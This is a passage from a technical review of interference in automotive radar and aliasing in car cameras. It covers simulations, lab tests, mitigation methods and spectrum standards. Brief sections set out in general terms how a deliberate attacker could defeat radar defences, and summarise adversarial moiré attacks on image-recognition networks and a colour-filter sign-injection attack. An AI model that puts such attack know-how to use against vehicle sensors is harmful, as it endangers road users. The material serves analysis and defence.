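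But the settings may not vary much. Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, argue that manufacturers use only a limited number of configurations, which makes interference between similar chirps likely. Two cars of the same model may well carry the same radar with the same software. Their simulation assumes the extreme case, in which all radars of one type use the same waveform.

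The disagreement matters because simulations that treat all interference as noise leave out ghosts, and those that use identical radars probably exaggerate them. A count of the waveforms used on real roads would largely settle the disagreement.

### The US radar congestion study

Engineers foresaw the problem when few cars had radar. Goppelt (2010) observed that a comfort function might simply switch off during interference, but future safety functions would need very low failure rates.

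The US road safety agency, NHTSA, commissioned *Radar Congestion Study* (Buller, Wilson and colleagues, September 2018), for which researchers in Michigan interviewed nine carmakers and suppliers and simulated several traffic scenes. The companies knew about interference but had done only limited testing for it, typically with one radar against one other. Carmakers relied largely on their suppliers' tests. Some manufacturers said their radars could suffer interference from similar units nearby, which gives some support to the concern about matching waveforms.

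In a scene from a conference paper by Buller, Garbarino and colleagues, a car travelling at 80 km/h approaches a slower car on a two-lane road, while oncoming cars pass at an average spacing of 15 m, all with forward radars. The simulated radar tracked the slower car continuously from 196 m without interference but only from 21 m with it, which at a closing speed of 60 km/h is 1.3 seconds before impact. The interference was 34 dB, or about 2,500 times, stronger than the echo of the reference target, a 1 m² object at 100 m. They also found that interference could affect rear-facing radars, such as those that watch the blind spot, even more, because the forward radars of cars behind them transmit with more power.

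These figures describe a generic radar with no protection. The study estimated that a narrow receiver filter, which many manufacturers already used, would reduce the interference by about 10 dB. The model also left out the blocking of signals by other cars, but this probably matters less. By the study's formula, oncoming cars between 21 and 36 m away contribute about two fifths of the total power, so removing all the cars behind them would lower the total by only about 4 dB. The model treated interference purely as noise, so it could not produce ghosts.

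The study is therefore more useful as an estimate of how much interference a radar should withstand than as a forecast of how real cars would behave. In 2017 the US communications regulator widened the band for car radars from 76–77 GHz to 76–81 GHz, which made overlaps less likely. But NHTSA's *Estimating Impacts of Mutual Interference of Automotive Radars* (2018) noted that radars were using more bandwidth and transmitting for a larger share of the time, both of which made overlaps more likely.

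### The General Motors simulation

The most detailed recent study, from General Motors, is *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues, 2026). It simulated a radar's signal from transmission to detection on a highway with three lanes in each direction between concrete walls. Vehicles blocked signals and the walls reflected them.

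In three traffic scenes, the car under test had a clear line of sight to 31 of 49 vehicles in the lightest traffic, 33 of 143 in the medium scene and 23 of 334 in the densest.

They also varied the number of radars on each vehicle. The simplest arrangement had one long-range radar at the front. The next added two blind-spot radars at the rear corners, and the fullest had seven radars around the vehicle. The researchers drew each radar's settings at random from a range for its type. Long-range radars, for example, had slopes of 9 to 11 MHz per microsecond, while blind-spot radars had slopes of 35 to 39. The starting frequency could be anywhere from 77 to 81 GHz.

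For each combination, the researchers varied the share of vehicles that carry radar (the penetration rate) and counted how often the radar under test detected its target. Without countermeasures, the probability of detection stayed above 95% in light traffic but fell below 20% in heavier traffic with high penetration rates. Vehicles with seven radars caused the steepest decline.

Interference was worse in the medium-density scene than in the densest one, because nearby vehicles in dense traffic shielded the radar from those farther away. A test in the thickest traffic could therefore miss the worst case.

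A detection probability of 20% would badly impair tracking. The simulated radars produced 25 to 30 frames a second, so they would detect the target five or six times a second on average. But if each frame were independent of the last, the chance of detecting the target in any given three consecutive frames would be 0.8%, so a tracker that requires three detections in a row would often confirm the target late.

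The researchers then compared four ways of reducing interference, all taken from MOSARIM, a European research project that began in 2010.

| Rank | Technique | How it works | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-frequency coding | Radars synchronise, for example by satellite navigation, and use separate slots of time and frequency | Stayed high even at high penetration rates |
| 2 | Preset frequency bands | Radars use different bands depending on their position on the car | Improved, but less so at high penetration rates in medium and dense traffic |
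| 3 | Preset polarisation | Radars use radio waves with different orientations, which suppresses interference by about 15 dB | Improved moderately, though reflections can change the orientation |
| 4 | Time dithering | Each radar adds random delays between its chirps | Hardly changed |

The best-performing technique also requires the most cooperation, since radars from different manufacturers would have to share a clock and follow common rules. Time dithering did poorly partly because of how the simulation was designed. Random delays break up a steady pattern between similar chirps, but the simulated radars already had random settings and seldom formed such patterns. Dithering might help more on a road full of identical radars, particularly against ghosts.

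### Laboratory and outdoor tests

Longman and colleagues checked their simulation with real radars. They placed up to 30 small interfering radars around three radars under test, which they labelled A, B and C. They ran some tests in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, and others outdoors.

In the chamber, with the interfering radars 7 m away, radar A's noise floor rose by 2.5 dB when 5 of them were active, 5 dB with 15 and 8 dB with 30. For radar B, the echo from a test reflector weakened relative to the noise by only about 1, 2.5 and 4 dB in the same three cases. The same interference can affect two designs differently, so a result for one radar doesn't apply to another.

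The researchers placed 15 weak radars outdoors, 5, 10 and 15 m from radar A, to imitate long-range radars at 55, 110 and 165 m. The substitution works because a direct signal weakens with the square of distance, so a radar 11 times closer needs only 1/121 of the power. The noise floor rose by 6.5 dB, within about 1.5 dB of the simulated value. This rise shortens the detection range by 31%, according to the radar equation.

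Radar B lost much more range in its own outdoor test. As the number of active interfering radars grew to 30, its maximum detection range fell from 200 m to 80 m. A target at 180 m began to fade with 7 radars active and disappeared after 12. The echo from a target at 180 m is less than 2 dB stronger than the echo from the same target at the 200 m limit, which leaves little margin for detection.

The last ten radars in this test used waveforms similar to radar B's and caused the largest drop in signal-to-noise ratio when switched on. This is direct evidence that similar chirps do more harm, but the radars were chosen deliberately, so the test does not measure how often similar radars meet on the road.

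The chamber tests also showed that a raised noise floor can cause either false positives or false negatives. Radar C had a fixed detection threshold, and interference filled its output with false positives. Radar B used CFAR detection, which raises the threshold along with the noise. It produced no such false positives, but it lost some of its weaker detections.

### Evidence from real roads

The strongest figures for lost detections and range come from simulations and staged tests. The General Motors tests confirm that many radars at once can shorten a radar's range, but the researchers chose the number, distance and waveforms of the interfering radars. *COSMOS dataset for co-existence/ interference analysis and simultaneous scene representation* contains radar and video recordings from trials closer to everyday driving, designed to measure how interference affects adaptive cruise control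 and cross-traffic warnings.

No one appears to have publicly traced a crash or phantom braking event on a public road to another car's radar, so there is no basis for estimating how often interference causes harm. People in the industry have generally judged the present risk to be small. In 2016 a product manager at the chipmaker NXP said the company did not yet see a problem but knew one would come. A few years later, Aydogdu and colleagues, some of whom worked for Volvo and the supplier Veoneer, wrote that interference already affected radars to some extent but was unlikely to cause problems customers would notice. In 2026 Bazzi and colleagues, one of whom works at NXP, still described interference as "not critical today". Longman and colleagues called current levels manageable that year because relatively few vehicles have radar.

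These judgements come from people who know the equipment, but some of them work for companies that sell it, and the papers offer little data from traffic to support what they say. The lack of cases traced to interference is also weak evidence, because interference is easy to overlook. According to the US study, some radars discard the spoiled chirps or lower their sensitivity, and some systems switch off the affected function and notify the driver. A driver may therefore notice only a warning message, or nothing.

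When a car brakes for no apparent reason, an investigator may not be able to identify interference from the stored data, because distinguishing interference from an echo requires the raw radar signal. Of the three radars in the General Motors tests, only radar A, an engineering sample, recorded that signal.

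## Choosing a defence against radar interference

Engineers can defend against interference by changing how or when radars transmit, so that their chirps overlap less often, or by cleaning up the received signal to limit the damage when they do overlap. One radar can use both approaches, but every method has a drawback. It may use more spectrum or computing power, lose weak echoes, or require an agreement among manufacturers.

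### Random changes of frequency, timing or slope

A manufacturer can make its radars vary their signals at random without consulting anyone else. Miccoli and colleagues think radars now on the market probably pick one starting frequency and keep it.

Random delays between chirps, the time dithering described earlier, work mainly against ghost targets. Changing the chirp slope also breaks up a ghost, but it changes the radar's maximum range. The example radar accepts beat frequencies up to 10 MHz, which correspond to 150 m at a slope of 10 MHz per microsecond but only 75 m at 20 MHz per microsecond.

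Starting chirps at random frequencies can avoid the other radar's signal entirely. This requires spare spectrum, and changing the starting frequency within a block of chirps (a frame) makes speed harder to measure. For an object 75 m away, starting a chirp 1 MHz higher shifts the echo's phase by half a cycle, which is more than the shift from a closing speed of 20 m/s in the first section's example. The software can correct for each known frequency change, but the correction depends on the object's distance.

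Bazzi and colleagues compared changing the frequency once per frame with changing it for every chirp. They simulated an 8 km highway with three lanes in each direction and up to 270 vehicles per kilometre. Every vehicle had either one front radar or four corner radars. The settings came from proposals for a future band around 140 GHz, though the researchers expect their conclusions to hold at other frequencies.

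The front radars sent frames of 2,000 chirps, each 150 MHz wide. The researchers counted a frame as lost if interference spoiled 5% of its chirps, a limit they describe as pessimistic. They counted the radar as failing if it lost three frames in a row, which takes about 77 milliseconds.

Changing frequency every frame makes a radar less likely to lose several frames in a row. With ten interfering radars in reach and 3 GHz of spectrum, a radar that keeps its frequency has a calculated chance of about 33% of losing three given consecutive frames, because a neighbour whose signal overlaps once keeps overlapping. If all the radars pick a new frequency for each frame, the chance falls to about 6%.

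The same formulas give chirp-by-chirp changes a negligible chance of failure, and the researchers rank this method best if enough spectrum is available. But the formulas treat a frame as lost only if a single interferer spoils 100 of its chirps. In this example, each interferer spoils about 28 on average, so ten together would spoil about 260. The formulas therefore overrate the method when there are many interferers.

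The later simulation by Miccoli and colleagues counts all spoiled chirps together and allows up to 20% of the chirps in a frame to be spoiled. For front radars, changing settings from chirp to chirp ranked last when spectrum was scarce and first only when it was very plentiful. The researchers add that such rapid, arbitrary changes are still hard to build into a radar.

### Measuring interference first

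A radar transmits for only part of the time and can use the pauses to check whether its band is free. Miccoli and colleagues call this collision avoidance. Their simulated radar measures the power it receives between two frames and switches to a new random frequency if that power exceeds a threshold. They compared this with collision detection, in which the radar counts the chirps spoiled by interference in each frame and changes frequency if there are too many.

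On a highway with 150 vehicles per kilometre, collision detection worked best for front radars when spectrum was scarce. With more spectrum, collision avoidance worked better if its threshold was low enough to react to faint signals. Corner radars use chirps ten times as wide, and for them collision avoidance beat random frame-by-frame changes only with more than 6 GHz of spectrum, which is more than the 5 GHz in today's band.

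Collision avoidance measures interference during the pauses between a radar's own transmissions, so it can misjudge which radars are harmful. The simulated front radars transmit for 12.8 milliseconds and then pause for the same time. Another radar that transmits at exactly the same times does the most damage, but collision avoidance misses it because that radar is silent during the pauses. A radar that transmits only during the pauses does no harm but still triggers a frequency change. Collision detection avoids both errors, but with the setting that worked best, it reacts only after a frame is lost.

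In *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) let each simulated radar learn from its own results. Each radar could choose from 21 combinations of three frequency bands and seven starting times. After each frame of 256 chirps, it estimated the strength of its echo relative to interference and noise, then became more likely to repeat choices that had worked well.

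The "regret" in the title is the difference between the result a radar obtained and the result a better choice would have given. One version of the algorithm compares the radar's results with those the best single combination would have given. The other checks whether replacing each combination with another would have helped. In both, the average regret shrinks towards zero over time.

In a test with four radars that started in sync, random choices led to signal collisions in about 35% of the time-frequency slots. The version that compares with the best single combination reduced this to about 3%, and the other version reduced it to zero. Learning took about ten frames, or 77 milliseconds, in which two cars closing at 260 km/h get 5.5 m nearer. When new cars joined a simulation of moving traffic, signal collisions rose, then subsided within three to five frames.

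These tests involved at most eight radars sharing 21 combinations. On the highway that Bazzi and colleagues simulated, a front radar could have more than 20 potential interferers, so there might be no free combination. Irregular chirp times also produce strong sidelobes in the speed measurement, which Pan and colleagues leave to more advanced processing. They measured signal quality and collisions, but not how often such a radar would detect an object or report one that wasn't there.

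### Fixed conventions and agreed schedules

The simplest form of coordination is a convention that every radar follows without exchanging messages. The MOSARIM project proposed choosing the frequency band by compass direction, so that oncoming cars would use different bands. Bazzi and colleagues found that this usually made interference worse, because each radar had only half the spectrum for its random frequency changes. A separate band for each of four directions would require at least 6 GHz in total for corner radars that sweep 1.5 GHz.

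MOSARIM proposed polarising the waves of all front radars at 45 degrees, so that waves from oncoming cars are at right angles to a car's own. However, bumpers tend to rotate the polarisation, and waves from radars off to the side are no longer at right angles.

Cars can divide the spectrum more precisely by scheduling their radars. Aydogdu and colleagues describe a system in which each car broadcasts the starting times of its radars. Nearby cars store these times and choose different ones. The messages could travel over an existing car-to-car radio link, or the radar hardware could send them during its pauses. The cars' clocks must agree to within one or two microseconds. Earlier work using this method reduced interference significantly within a few tens of milliseconds.

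Scheduling radar transmissions would require every manufacturer to adopt the same messages, clock and priority rules, and older cars would still transmit at any time. A failed schedule could also do more harm than random settings, because if scheduled radars use matching chirps, two that take the same slot can produce a strong ghost target instead of noise.

A schedule that avoids every collision between radar signals can still distort a radar's measurements. When Pan and colleagues assigned each radar a slot in advance, the repeating frequency pattern produced false peaks in the speed measurement. A less regular pattern could avoid them.

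### Coded waveforms

A radar can also mark its signal so that the receiver recognises it. A phase-coded radar switches the phase of its wave in a known sequence and compares the signals it receives with delayed copies of that sequence. Its own echo closely matches one of the copies, but a signal with a different code does not, so it forms no clear ghost.

The other signal's power remains, however. A code that switches 300 million times a second takes up roughly the same bandwidth as the example chirp and has about 2.3 million elements in 256 repetitions of 30 microseconds. In the earlier example with both cars at 100 m, the other radar's signal was 12,600 times as strong as the echo. Adding up 2.3 million elements makes the echo about 180 times as strong as the interference, the same ratio as for two crossing chirps. By this estimate, unsynchronised codes remove ghosts but leave the noise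 floor as high as before.

According to Aydogdu and colleagues, the main drawback of coded radar is that it needs very fast converters to digitise the whole signal. A chirp radar digitises only the much narrower range of beat frequencies. Another option, OFDM, sends many carrier frequencies at once, as mobile networks do, and can also carry data. It normally needs a fast converter too, but stepping through the band in narrow pieces reduces the required rate from 1 GHz to 50 MHz in their example.

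They also propose a slower chirp that sweeps 1 GHz in 10 milliseconds instead of 20 microseconds. Two such chirps interfere with each other only if they start at almost the same time. By their estimate, more than 6,000 slow chirps could share the band with acceptable interference, compared with 12 ordinary ones. But the radar would have to work out speed from a single chirp, and signals leaking from its transmitter into its receiver would be harder to remove. When they published the idea, they were still planning to test it on an experimental radar.

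### Blanking the spoiled samples

When interference still gets through, the receiver must first find the corrupted samples. The bursts are usually strong, so a simple detector can flag any sample above a threshold. Blanking then sets the flagged samples to zero.

In the previous section's example, a crossing chirp spoiled 2 of 30 microseconds. Blanking them leaves 28, or 93% of the echo's samples. If this happens in every chirp, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by 0.3 dB and a maximum range of 200 m shrinks to about 197 m.

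The gap also interrupts the echo's steady tone, which makes a strong echo leak into neighbouring distances. The leakage reaches about (2/28)², or 1/200, of the echo's power and extends mainly over 7.5 m on either side. For a car with a radar cross-section of 10 m², the leakage is as strong as the echo from an object with a cross-section of 0.05 m². Even a pedestrian with a cross-section of 0.1 m² returns a slightly stronger echo than that.

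If ten such interferers hit the same chirp without overlapping, blanking removes 20 microseconds and leaves 10. The signal-to-noise ratio falls to a third, a loss of 4.8 dB, and if this happens in every chirp, the range drops from 200 to 152 m. Bursts that arrive at random times partly overlap, so about 15 microseconds remain on average and the range is about 168 m.

The gaps increase leakage much more than they reduce range. Within a single chirp, ten random gaps produce leakage with about a sixteenth of the strong echo's power, enough to hide a pedestrian with a radar cross-section of 0.6 m² beside the car. Combining 256 chirps reduces this leakage relative to the echo by a factor of up to 256 if the gaps fall at different times in each chirp. If they fall at the same times, the leakage grows in step with the echo and its relative strength doesn't change.

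The length of each gap is 20 MHz, the full width of the receiver's filter, divided by the difference between the two slopes. A chirp with a slope of 11 MHz per microsecond instead of 20 can therefore spoil 20 microseconds instead of 2, so one radar with a similar slope can spoil as many samples as ten with dissimilar slopes. If the slopes are identical and the timing is close, the interference covers the entire chirp, and blanking has to discard everything or leave the ghost in place.

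### Rebuilding the gap or separating the signals

Software can estimate the missing samples instead of leaving zeros. Echoes are steady tones, so the software can find the main tones in the clean samples and continue them across the gap. This reduces leakage from strong echoes. It works less well for echoes too weak to identify in the clean samples, and the estimate adds no new information about them. Aydogdu and colleagues note that such methods can keep the target's response but lose information and introduce artefacts.

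Another approach removes the interference while keeping the echo that arrived at the same moment. Oswald, Kulmer and Pernkopf (2025), in *On the Fractional Fourier Transform for FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation*, separate the two signals by their shapes on a graph of frequency against time. After mixing, an echo is a horizontal line on this graph and a crossing chirp is a sloping one. An ordinary Fourier transform compresses horizontal lines into peaks. The fractional Fourier transform rotates the graph, so lines with a particular slope form peaks instead.

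The program tries 256 rotations and looks for the strongest peak. If the peak is at least 100 times as strong as the signal around it, the program sets it to zero and searches again, until no such peak remains. Real echoes lose little because rotation spreads their power over many samples. The search leaves out rotations close to the ordinary Fourier transform, where echoes also form peaks, so it cannot remove an interferer whose slope is almost the same as the radar's own.

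On 250 simulated maps of range and speed, the method beat both blanking and a filter on every measure, including the rates of correct and false detections. The choice of measure matters, because blanking exactly the spoiled samples gave a low average error but still did not detect objects well.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With the 896 samples per chirp the researchers used, each pass takes roughly 400,000 multiplications, compared with several thousand for an ordinary fast Fourier transform. One pass can remove several interferers if their lines do not cross on the graph. If ten lines all cross one another, the program needs ten passes, or about a billion multiplications for 256 chirps at one receiving antenna.

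Oswald and colleagues also tried the method on one frame of real radar data. Judging by the clean frame that followed, it recovered the hidden objects almost perfectly. The researchers have not yet dealt with interference that arrives by several routes or overloads the receiver. An overloaded receiver does not record the echo properly, so later processing cannot fully restore it.

Neural networks can learn to separate echoes from interference by training on examples of corrupted and clean data. Pan and colleagues warn that receiver-side methods in general, including neural networks, become less effective as the number of interference sources grows, and that some networks add delay and require more computation. A network tends to produce signals like those in its training data, so in unfamiliar traffic it might remove a weak echo or add a false one, and the result would still look clean.

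### Signs that a defence is failing

An engineer can recognise many of these failures afterwards if the radar records its frequency changes and the share of samples it discards or repairs.

| Defence | Likely cause of failure | Sign in the recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | Too many radars for the available spectrum | Lost frames at irregular intervals, more often in busy traffic |
| Measuring first | No free band, or another radar transmitting in step | Constant frequency changes, or none while many chirps are spoiled |
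| Agreed schedule | Lost messages, clock errors or cars that do not take part | A ghost or raised noise floor that lasts until a car changes its slot |
| Coded waveform | A strong radar nearby | Raised noise floor without a ghost |
| Blanking | Many interferers, or one with a similar slope | Few usable samples, and weak objects lost beside strong ones |
| Rebuilding or separation | A wrong estimate of the echoes or the interference | A weak object that is absent after repair but visible in neighbouring frames, or the reverse |

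The last failure is the hardest to find because the repaired map may look normal. An engineer can check for it by adding recorded interference to clean radar data and comparing the detections before and after the repair.

### The dispute over a common standard

A manufacturer can defend against interference on its own by varying the radar settings across its fleet, changing frequency after a spoiled frame and repairing the received signal. Bazzi and colleagues concentrate on methods that need no cooperation between manufacturers because they do not expect agreement on shared rules for several years.

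Longman and colleagues found that synchronised radars performed best, and they call for cooperative management of the spectrum. Aydogdu and colleagues argue that radars need a transmission standard to operate free of interference. They wanted the industry to influence regulators before higher frequency bands opened, since rules are easier to set before millions of radars are in use.

Incentives are part of the case for a standard. In the simulation by Bazzi and colleagues, failures became about ten times rarer when every radar transmitted 25% of the time instead of 50%. But if one manufacturer made this change alone, its radars would collect only half as much echo energy, and much of the benefit would go to drivers of other makes. Transmitting at higher power strengthens a radar's own echoes but increases interference for everyone else.

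Pan and colleagues use game theory to argue that radars can reach a state in which none can improve its own reception by changing its behaviour, even though a different arrangement would be better for all of them. Several such states may exist, and radars that learn independently may settle on choices that clash.

Manufacturers do have their own reasons to adopt some defences. A large manufacturer's cars often meet one another, and identical radars are the most likely to create ghosts, so the manufacturer has good reason to vary the chirps within its own fleet. It has less reason to reduce the noise that its radars cause in other makes of car. A standard would therefore be most useful for limiting how much of the shared spectrum each radar fills.

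It is less clear how well a standard would work while only some cars follow it. Bazzi et al., Miccoli et al. and Pan et al. each simulated traffic in which every radar used the same method. Real traffic would mix old and new radars for many years, and a schedule that works only when nearly everyone takes part would bring little benefit at first. A radar that changes frequency after interference spoils a frame can bring some benefit as soon as it goes on sale.

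Regulators have so far set general limits instead of schedules. In *Permitting Radar Services in the 76-81 GHz Band* (2017), the US communications regulator, the FCC, lowered the power limit for amateur radio in the band to match that for radar. It also confined certain fixed radars to airport areas so that their signals would not reach public roads. According to a 2024 FCC notice, anyone may operate a radar in this band without an individual licence if the radar meets the technical rules. These measures help protect car radars from other users of the band, but Bazzi and colleagues describe the regulation of car radars as loose and uncoordinated.

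Europe is preparing more spectrum for radar. Miccoli and colleagues cite a European Commission decision of April 2026 on harmonising the use of 116 to 260 GHz for radar and similar devices. They also cite a draft technical report from the standards body ETSI on how car radars could share two bands between 122.25 and 148.5 GHz. Such a report can inform a later standard but does not bind manufacturers.

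The wider of the two bands covers 14.5 GHz. Two 150 MHz chirps placed there at random would overlap by at least half in about 1% of cases, compared with 5% in a 3 GHz band. The extra room would make random changes far more effective and a schedule less urgent, provided radars do not use it for wider chirps. The extra spectrum would not help cars already on the road, because their radars will remain in the old band.

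### Why these methods need not stop a deliberate attacker

Methods for handling accidental interference assume that the other signal is unrelated to the radar it disturbs, but an attacker can adapt to what the radar sends. Random frequency changes make this harder, though they protect less if the attacker can follow them quickly enough. If a radar changes frequency whenever it measures interference, an attacker can drive it from one band to another. An attacker can also fill a shared schedule with false reservations.

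Repairing the received signal has a similar weakness. Blanking and separation remove only signals that look different from an echo, so a good imitation passes through. An attacker could also send so many mismatched bursts that the radar discards most of its own samples. Protection against deception therefore requires separate measures, such as signals that are hard to predict and cross-checks with cameras or lidar.

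## Striped patterns and flickering lights in camera images

A camera can record something false without any outside interference. Sampling a scene too sparsely causes aliasing, which can make a distant fence look like wide bars and a steady lamp appear to flash. No public investigation of a crash or phantom braking event appears to have named aliasing as the cause, so the evidence comes from optics, laboratory tests and staged attacks.

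### The finest stripes a camera can record

A camera needs more than two pixels per period (one bar plus one gap) to record a stripe pattern. With exactly two, the pixels may line up with the bars and gaps and record the pattern, or they may all straddle the edges and record an even grey. With fewer than two, the samples fit a coarser pattern as well as they fit the real one, and the coarser one appears in the image.

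A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has a focal length of 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels, so an object's width in the image is 1,663 pixels times its real width divided by its distance. A fence with a bar every 10 cm has a period of 3.3 pixels at 50 m and reaches the two-pixel limit at about 83 m. The bridge-beam shadows described in some phantom-braking complaints are much too far apart to cause this problem.

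At 150 m, each pixel covers 9 cm of the fence, while the bars repeat every 10 cm. Each pixel therefore falls about 1 cm further back in the pattern than the one before. After about ten pixels, these shifts add up to a full spacing and the pattern repeats, so the fence appears to have bars about 0.9 m apart.

These false bars are faint because each pixel averages the light over its own width. At 150 m that width covers nearly a full period of the fence, so only about 11% of the pattern's contrast remains before lens blur reduces it further. At 166 m each pixel covers exactly one period and the fence looks uniformly grey.

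The colour filter causes a stronger version of the same error at closer range. Only every second column of the chip has red elements, and the same is true of blue, so the camera can resolve the fence in these colours only up to about 42 m. At 75 m the red samples are 9 cm apart on the fence, which again produces false bars 0.9 m apart. Each photosite covers only 4.5 cm at this distance, so about 70% of the contrast remains, and the bars appear as bands of false colour. *SIDME* (2025), a paper on removing such patterns, reports far fewer of them in the green channel, where the samples are denser.

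Bands like these are a form of moiré, a large-scale pattern that appears when two fine, regular patterns overlap. One can be the camera's pixel grid, but *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) also gives overlapping fences as an example. If a bridge has two railings 1 m apart, each with a bar every 10 cm, a viewer 50 m from the nearer one sees bands about 5 m apart. These bands are already in the light that reaches the lens, so a better camera records them more clearly.

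The spacing of aliased bars also changes differently from that of real posts as the car approaches. In the example, as the distance falls from 150 m to 125 m, the gap between false bars shrinks from 10 pixels to 4, whereas the gap between real posts would grow from 10 pixels to 12. Software that compares successive frames can use this difference to reject the false bars.

### Shrinking the image before analysis

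Perception software often analyses a smaller image than the camera delivers to save computing time. The quickest way to shrink an image fourfold is to keep only every fourth pixel in each direction. The fence then reaches the two-pixel limit at 21 m instead of 83 m.

Carelessly shrinking an image by dropping pixels can do more harm than the sensor does. At 37.5 m, the remaining pixels are 9 cm apart on the fence, and the false bars are again 0.9 m apart. Each pixel covers only a quarter of the 9 cm spacing, so the bars keep about 92% of their contrast.

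The remedy is to filter the image before shrinking it. Averaging each block of four by four pixels cuts the contrast of the false bars to about 11%, and a smoother filter can remove more. Filtering all of the roughly two million pixels in a 1,920 × 1,080 image takes little time compared with running a neural network. However, the filter also removes the real bars beyond 21 m, so the fence looks like a nearly even surface, and an object as thin as a single bar may disappear as well.

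The same error can occur inside a neural network. Image-recognition networks process an image in layers, and many discard half the samples in each direction several times. Suppose one layer produces the values 1, 0, 1, 0 across a striped surface and the next keeps every second value. The result is all ones or all zeros, depending on where the stripes start. Moving the image sideways by one pixel switches between the two.

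Some networks keep the larger of each pair of values instead, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the pairs start at the first value, the repeating sequence 1, 1, 0, 0 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, which still has stripes. If they start at the second value, it becomes 1, 1, 1, which looks solid.

A network can learn to smooth its values before it discards any, but ordinary training does not ensure that it will. A designer can add a fixed blur before each step that discards values, but this removes some fine detail, adds computation and usually requires retraining. To test for aliasing, an engineer can shift a recorded image by one pixel at a time and run the network on each copy. If the network detects an obstacle in some copies but not in others, aliasing is a likely reason.

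### Optical filters and second cameras

Software cannot reliably undo aliasing that happened on the sensor chip, because a real pattern could have produced the same samples. An optical filter in front of the chip reduces aliasing by blurring the image before the chip samples it. One design splits each ray of light into two that land one pixel apart. For the fence at 75 m, this lowers the contrast of the coloured bands from about 70% to 11%. The filter also removes about 29% of the contrast from real detail that repeats every four pixels, which makes small or distant objects harder to recognise.

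Film studios face a similar problem when they film actors in front of LED walls. In *Moiré*, Phillips recommends slightly defocusing the camera or changing its distance from the wall. Defocusing a car's camera would work like a blur filter, with less control over how much detail it removes. A car cannot choose its distance from a fence, but the distance changes as the car moves, so a given false pattern seldom lasts long.

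A second camera with a different focal length can help identify moiré, because a real object should have the same measured width in both images. In the fence example, the first camera records false bars 0.9 m apart at 150 m, while a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would record them about 0.3 m apart. *Image Demoiréing Using Dual Camera Fusion on Mobile Phones* (2025) reports that when a phone's wide-angle camera records severe moiré from a screen, its ultra-wide camera usually doesn't. Many cars already have several forward cameras, though the one with the wider view records distant objects in less detail.

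### Repeated bars and wrong stereo distances

Repeated bars can also cause errors in a stereo camera even when both of its images are correct. The software has to find the same point in the left and right images, but each bar looks like its neighbour. If it matches a bar with the next one along, it calculates the wrong distance.

The distance comes from the disparity, the sideways shift of a point between the two images:

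disparity = focal length × camera separation / distance

With the same focal length and cameras 0.3 m apart, a fence at 50 m has a disparity of 10 pixels. If its bars are 0.5 m apart, they appear 16.6 pixels apart in each image. Matching a bar in one image to the neighbouring bar in the other can raise the disparity to 26.6 pixels, which makes the fence appear about 19 m away. The images have many more than two pixels per bar spacing, so sharper lenses and blur filters would not prevent this.

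In this example, the false distance is always three eighths of the true one. A car driving towards the fence at 20 m/s would therefore measure a surface approaching at only 7.5 m/s, like a vehicle ahead travelling at 12.5 m/s in the same direction. The estimated time to collision would still be correct, at 2.5 seconds. But if the fence stands on the outside of a bend, the car would normally turn before reaching it, while a false surface 19 m ahead could lie in the car's lane and cause phantom braking.

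When the bars are closer together than the cameras are to each other, the error can also make the fence seem farther away. With bars every 10 cm, an error of one bar can make a fence 50 m away appear to be 75 m away.

Software can discard any match that is barely better than the alternatives. This avoids assigning the fence a wrong distance but leaves it with none, which could turn a false positive into a false negative.

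A third camera can show which match is right if the three cameras are unevenly spaced. A camera midway between the first two reveals an error of one bar, because the wrong distance predicts a bar where the third image shows a gap. It misses an error of two bars, which puts the fence at 11.5 m, because the predicted position falls exactly on another bar. Placing the third camera 13 cm from one of the outer cameras, instead of 15 cm, reveals both errors. This method requires an extra camera, and all three must be kept aligned and synchronised.

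A stereo camera's second view does not guarantee a correct distance. In an experiment in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. Where the scratch caused a streak of light, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 m away, although the real surface was 21 m away. This error came from the scratch rather than from repeated bars.

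### The 2021 moiré experiments

Interest in moiré as a safety problem for neural networks goes back to *Moiré Attack (MA)*, a paper at the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Niu, Guo and Wang (2021) argued that a driverless car could misread the screens now common on streets, and ran two kinds of experiment.

In the first, they photographed images on four displays with three cameras from various angles, then gave the photos to an image-recognition network. They published examples that the network mislabelled, but no error rate.

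The paper's main figures come from its second experiment, which used 5,000 ordinary images that a network had classified correctly. The researchers simulated photographing each image on a screen, adding faint noise during the simulation and adjusting it until it misled the network. With changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, the network gave a wrong label every time. When the researchers aimed for a specific wrong label ("hen"), they succeeded in 97% of cases.

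These figures are weak evidence about moiré alone, because the researchers did not report how often the simulated moiré misled the network without the adjusted noise. A standard noise-only attack already succeeded in 98.9% of cases. Adding simulated moiré did make the attack harder to remove. After heavy image compression, the attack with moiré still succeeded in 93.8% of cases, compared with 28.6% for the noise-only attack. Four programs designed to remove moiré left the success rate above 97%.

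An accidental moiré pattern does not contain noise chosen to deceive a particular network, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might struggle to control a real sensor's noise. Moiré also depends on viewing distance. At 10 m, monitor pixels 0.5 mm apart are too fine for a car's lens to resolve, since each pixel of the example camera spans 12 of them. A roadside display with LEDs 2 cm apart is a more plausible source, since it reaches the two-pixel limit at about 17 m.

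Later work has dealt mostly with other uses of cameras. In *Through the Lens*, Tariq, Heo and colleagues (2025) found that real moiré from screens made programs that detect faked videos less accurate, and that software meant to remove the moiré reduced their accuracy further. According to Lee, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Moiré Zero*, moiré is hard to remove because the patterns vary so much in size, direction and colour. *MoireDB* (2025) explores training a network on moiré images instead, but this requires examples that resemble what the cameras will record.

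*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, cites a 2024 attack that exploits a camera's colour filter to insert a hidden traffic sign.

### Why a steady LED can look dark or flash

Many LED lamps switch on and off faster than people can notice, often to control their brightness, so a short camera exposure can fall entirely between two pulses. In *LED flicker*, Deegan (2018) notes that LED lighting and car cameras developed largely independently, so the problem became clear only as both spread.

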